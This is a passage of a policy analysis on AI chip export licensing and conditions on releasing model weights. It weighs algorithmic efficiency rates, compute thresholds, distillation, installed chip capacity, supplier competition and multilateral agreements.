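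*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found a much faster fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. For each level, it fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines fell 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

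A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objects that a few wasteful models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, account for most of the higher figure, because their developers used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Epoch's estimates for more recent models support the objection. DeepSeek V4 Pro equaled GPT-5's score eight months later with about a seventh of the compute, a rate of roughly 18-fold a year. Comparing it with Grok 4 instead gives a rate of nearly 200-fold a year. The compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but errors in them are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

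The rate determines how long a threshold keeps a capability covered. Take a model that needed 5 × 10^26 operations, as Grok 4 did.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Source | Time until 10^26 is enough | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Older estimates | 18 months | 43 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 8 months | 20 months |
| 20-fold | MIRI's forecast for the next year | 6 months | 16 months |

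Training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If DeepSeek's runs grew that fast from V4 Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 operations, they would pass 10^26 around September 2027. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would then start to cover the leading open developers, provided that a condition applied to their chips. At the same growth rate, lowering the threshold tenfold would add only one year of coverage, and it would bring in many more developers.

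Small developers may also benefit less from new methods than these rates suggest. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. If efficiency gains generally grow with the size of the run, a developer that stays below a threshold would miss some of them. But the researchers tested no runs larger than 10^18 operations, and the pattern may not hold at a hundred million times that scale.

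### Distillation from stronger models

A developer can use even less compute by training on a stronger model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and used 3 percent of the compute.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that distillation explains why the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. On this account, the lag is the time it takes to collect a new model's answers, train on them and release the result. Anthropic, whose models Moonshot allegedly distilled, also wants the government to disrupt distillation and tighten access to computing power.

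The steady gap is weak evidence by itself, because it would also appear if both countries' developers improved at the same speed, or if Chinese developers learned from published research. Moonshot AI says new architecture and better training methods made K3 about 2.5 times more efficient than K2, which came out a year earlier. That is a respectable gain from ordinary engineering, but it is slower than any of the rates in the table, so distillation may also have helped.

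If distillation explains much of the gap, promises about weights will do less than their supporters hope. A closed developer could comply fully with the sample clause, and its model's abilities would still reach the public a few months later through another developer's open model. Restricting bulk access to the model's answers would then matter more than restricting copies of its weights.

### Chips already sold

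A new license condition can't bind a buyer that already has its chips, but those chips will be a shrinking share of total capacity. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that installed capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the chips in place today would provide 30 percent of all capacity in a year and 9 percent in two. Growth may be slowing, since *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that quarterly sales have recently grown 2.5-fold a year. If installed capacity grew at that pace, the shares would be 40 and 16 percent.

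The shrinking share helps a condition aimed at the largest models of the day, because developers will need new chips to train them, but not one with a fixed threshold. Sixty thousand H100s will be able to perform 10^26 operations in 2029 as they could in 2024, provided enough of them still work.

A seller keeps a little leverage through maintenance, since chips fail and owners want replacements. BIS could also require a license for large rentals of existing American chips, as its November 2026 rule already does for Chinese customers, and make the license conditional on a promise from the tenant about releasing weights. A chip owner that trains its own models would still be free to publish them.

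### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

The chip industry objects that conditions drive customers to other suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the American industry's revenue, warned in its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule that the rule would encourage "alternate ecosystems" and make the United States look like "an unreliable supplier". It said customers would then design American technology out of their systems. As evidence of competition, it cited Alibaba's push to sell AI through its cloud overseas and Huawei's Arabic language model and new data center in Egypt.

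Much of the complaint concerned quotas. The rule allowed each country in its middle tier to import 790 million TPP, the export rules' measure of processing power, so India got the same amount as Luxembourg. That is about 50,000 H200s, roughly enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in two months. The association pointed out that a single large cloud company could use up a whole country's allowance.

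A weight-release condition would hardly affect a bank or a hospital that never publishes a model, because it doesn't limit the supply of chips. It would affect the Abu Dhabi institute that releases the Falcon models, which might look for a supplier with no such term. Any foreign buyer could also reasonably worry that Washington would change the terms later, since BIS issued, disowned and repealed the Diffusion Rule in under two years.

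The association sensibly proposed testing whether foreign products "comparable in quality and in sufficient quantities" are available. In 2026 they are not. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home. Developers who rent computing power also have few alternatives, because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

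The answer could change within a few years. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should widen from about threefold to ninefold over the same period. Huawei would therefore still be far behind, but it might have enough chips to supply a few foreign customers who object strongly to American terms.

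Some people argue that strict terms would bring that day closer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, has said that tighter controls speed up China's move to its own chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares a loose policy, in which Chinese firms rent from large American cloud companies, with strict enforcement. Under the loose policy, the American lead in computing power falls to fivefold by 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly and to threefold if it grows fast. Under strict enforcement, the lead in 2030 is seventeenfold with slow growth and fivefold with fast growth.

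If Huang is right that loose controls keep Chinese production slow and strict ones speed it up, the lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, though strict controls would have produced a larger lead in the meantime, twelvefold in 2027. But loose controls would help with weight-release conditions in a way these ratios leave out, because Chinese developers would be training in American companies' data centers, under contracts that could include a promise about the weights.

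### What partial coverage achieves

A condition that misses some developers can still delay the open release of a capability. If a covered developer withholds its weights, the capability becomes openly available when the best uncovered open developer matches it, so the delay equals that developer's lag. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch's comparison of open and closed models gives a lag of about four months. If a condition bound every American developer and no Chinese one, it would delay open release of the strongest capabilities by roughly four to nine months.

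Binding more developers to the condition often achieves little or nothing. Binding Anthropic delays no release as long as Anthropic keeps its weights private anyway. Binding Moonshot delays public access to a model of that quality only until DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai releases a comparable one, which may take weeks. For the condition to delay open release much longer than it would with American developers alone, all the developers with the best open models would have to accept it, and they have the strongest reasons to train on Huawei's chips.

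### An agreement among supplier states

Advanced AI chips depend on a few countries. American companies design most of them, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, South Korean companies make much of the memory, and Dutch and Japanese companies supply essential manufacturing equipment. If these governments agreed on one weight-release condition, a buyer couldn't avoid it by ordering from a different ally. Taiwan or South Korea could also license exports under its own law, instead of relying on the United States to claim authority over foreign-made goods. If the countries that host large data centers also joined, they could make a breach an offense, which would give local police more grounds to help than Singapore's police had in the Megaspeed case.

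The agreement would help most if its members also applied the condition at home. The United States would then need a law covering Google and Meta. Other governments would have good reason to insist on such a law, since their own developers would otherwise give up a freedom that American companies kept. The First Amendment would remain an obstacle to it, so the United States might have trouble meeting its commitment.

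Controls on memory and equipment would also keep the supply of uncovered chips small. Epoch AI calculates that even with ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, Huawei's output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. But a small supply is enough for one covered run, so the agreement would still not reach a Chinese developer using Huawei chips in a Chinese data center.

Only China could restrict the Chinese developers these conditions would not reach, and it could do so by regulating them directly, without controlling their access to chips. It has so far encouraged open models while also asking for controllability. It might accept limits on the few most dangerous releases if American developers were under the same limits, but it would have little reason to join an agreement that was also meant to keep chips from it.
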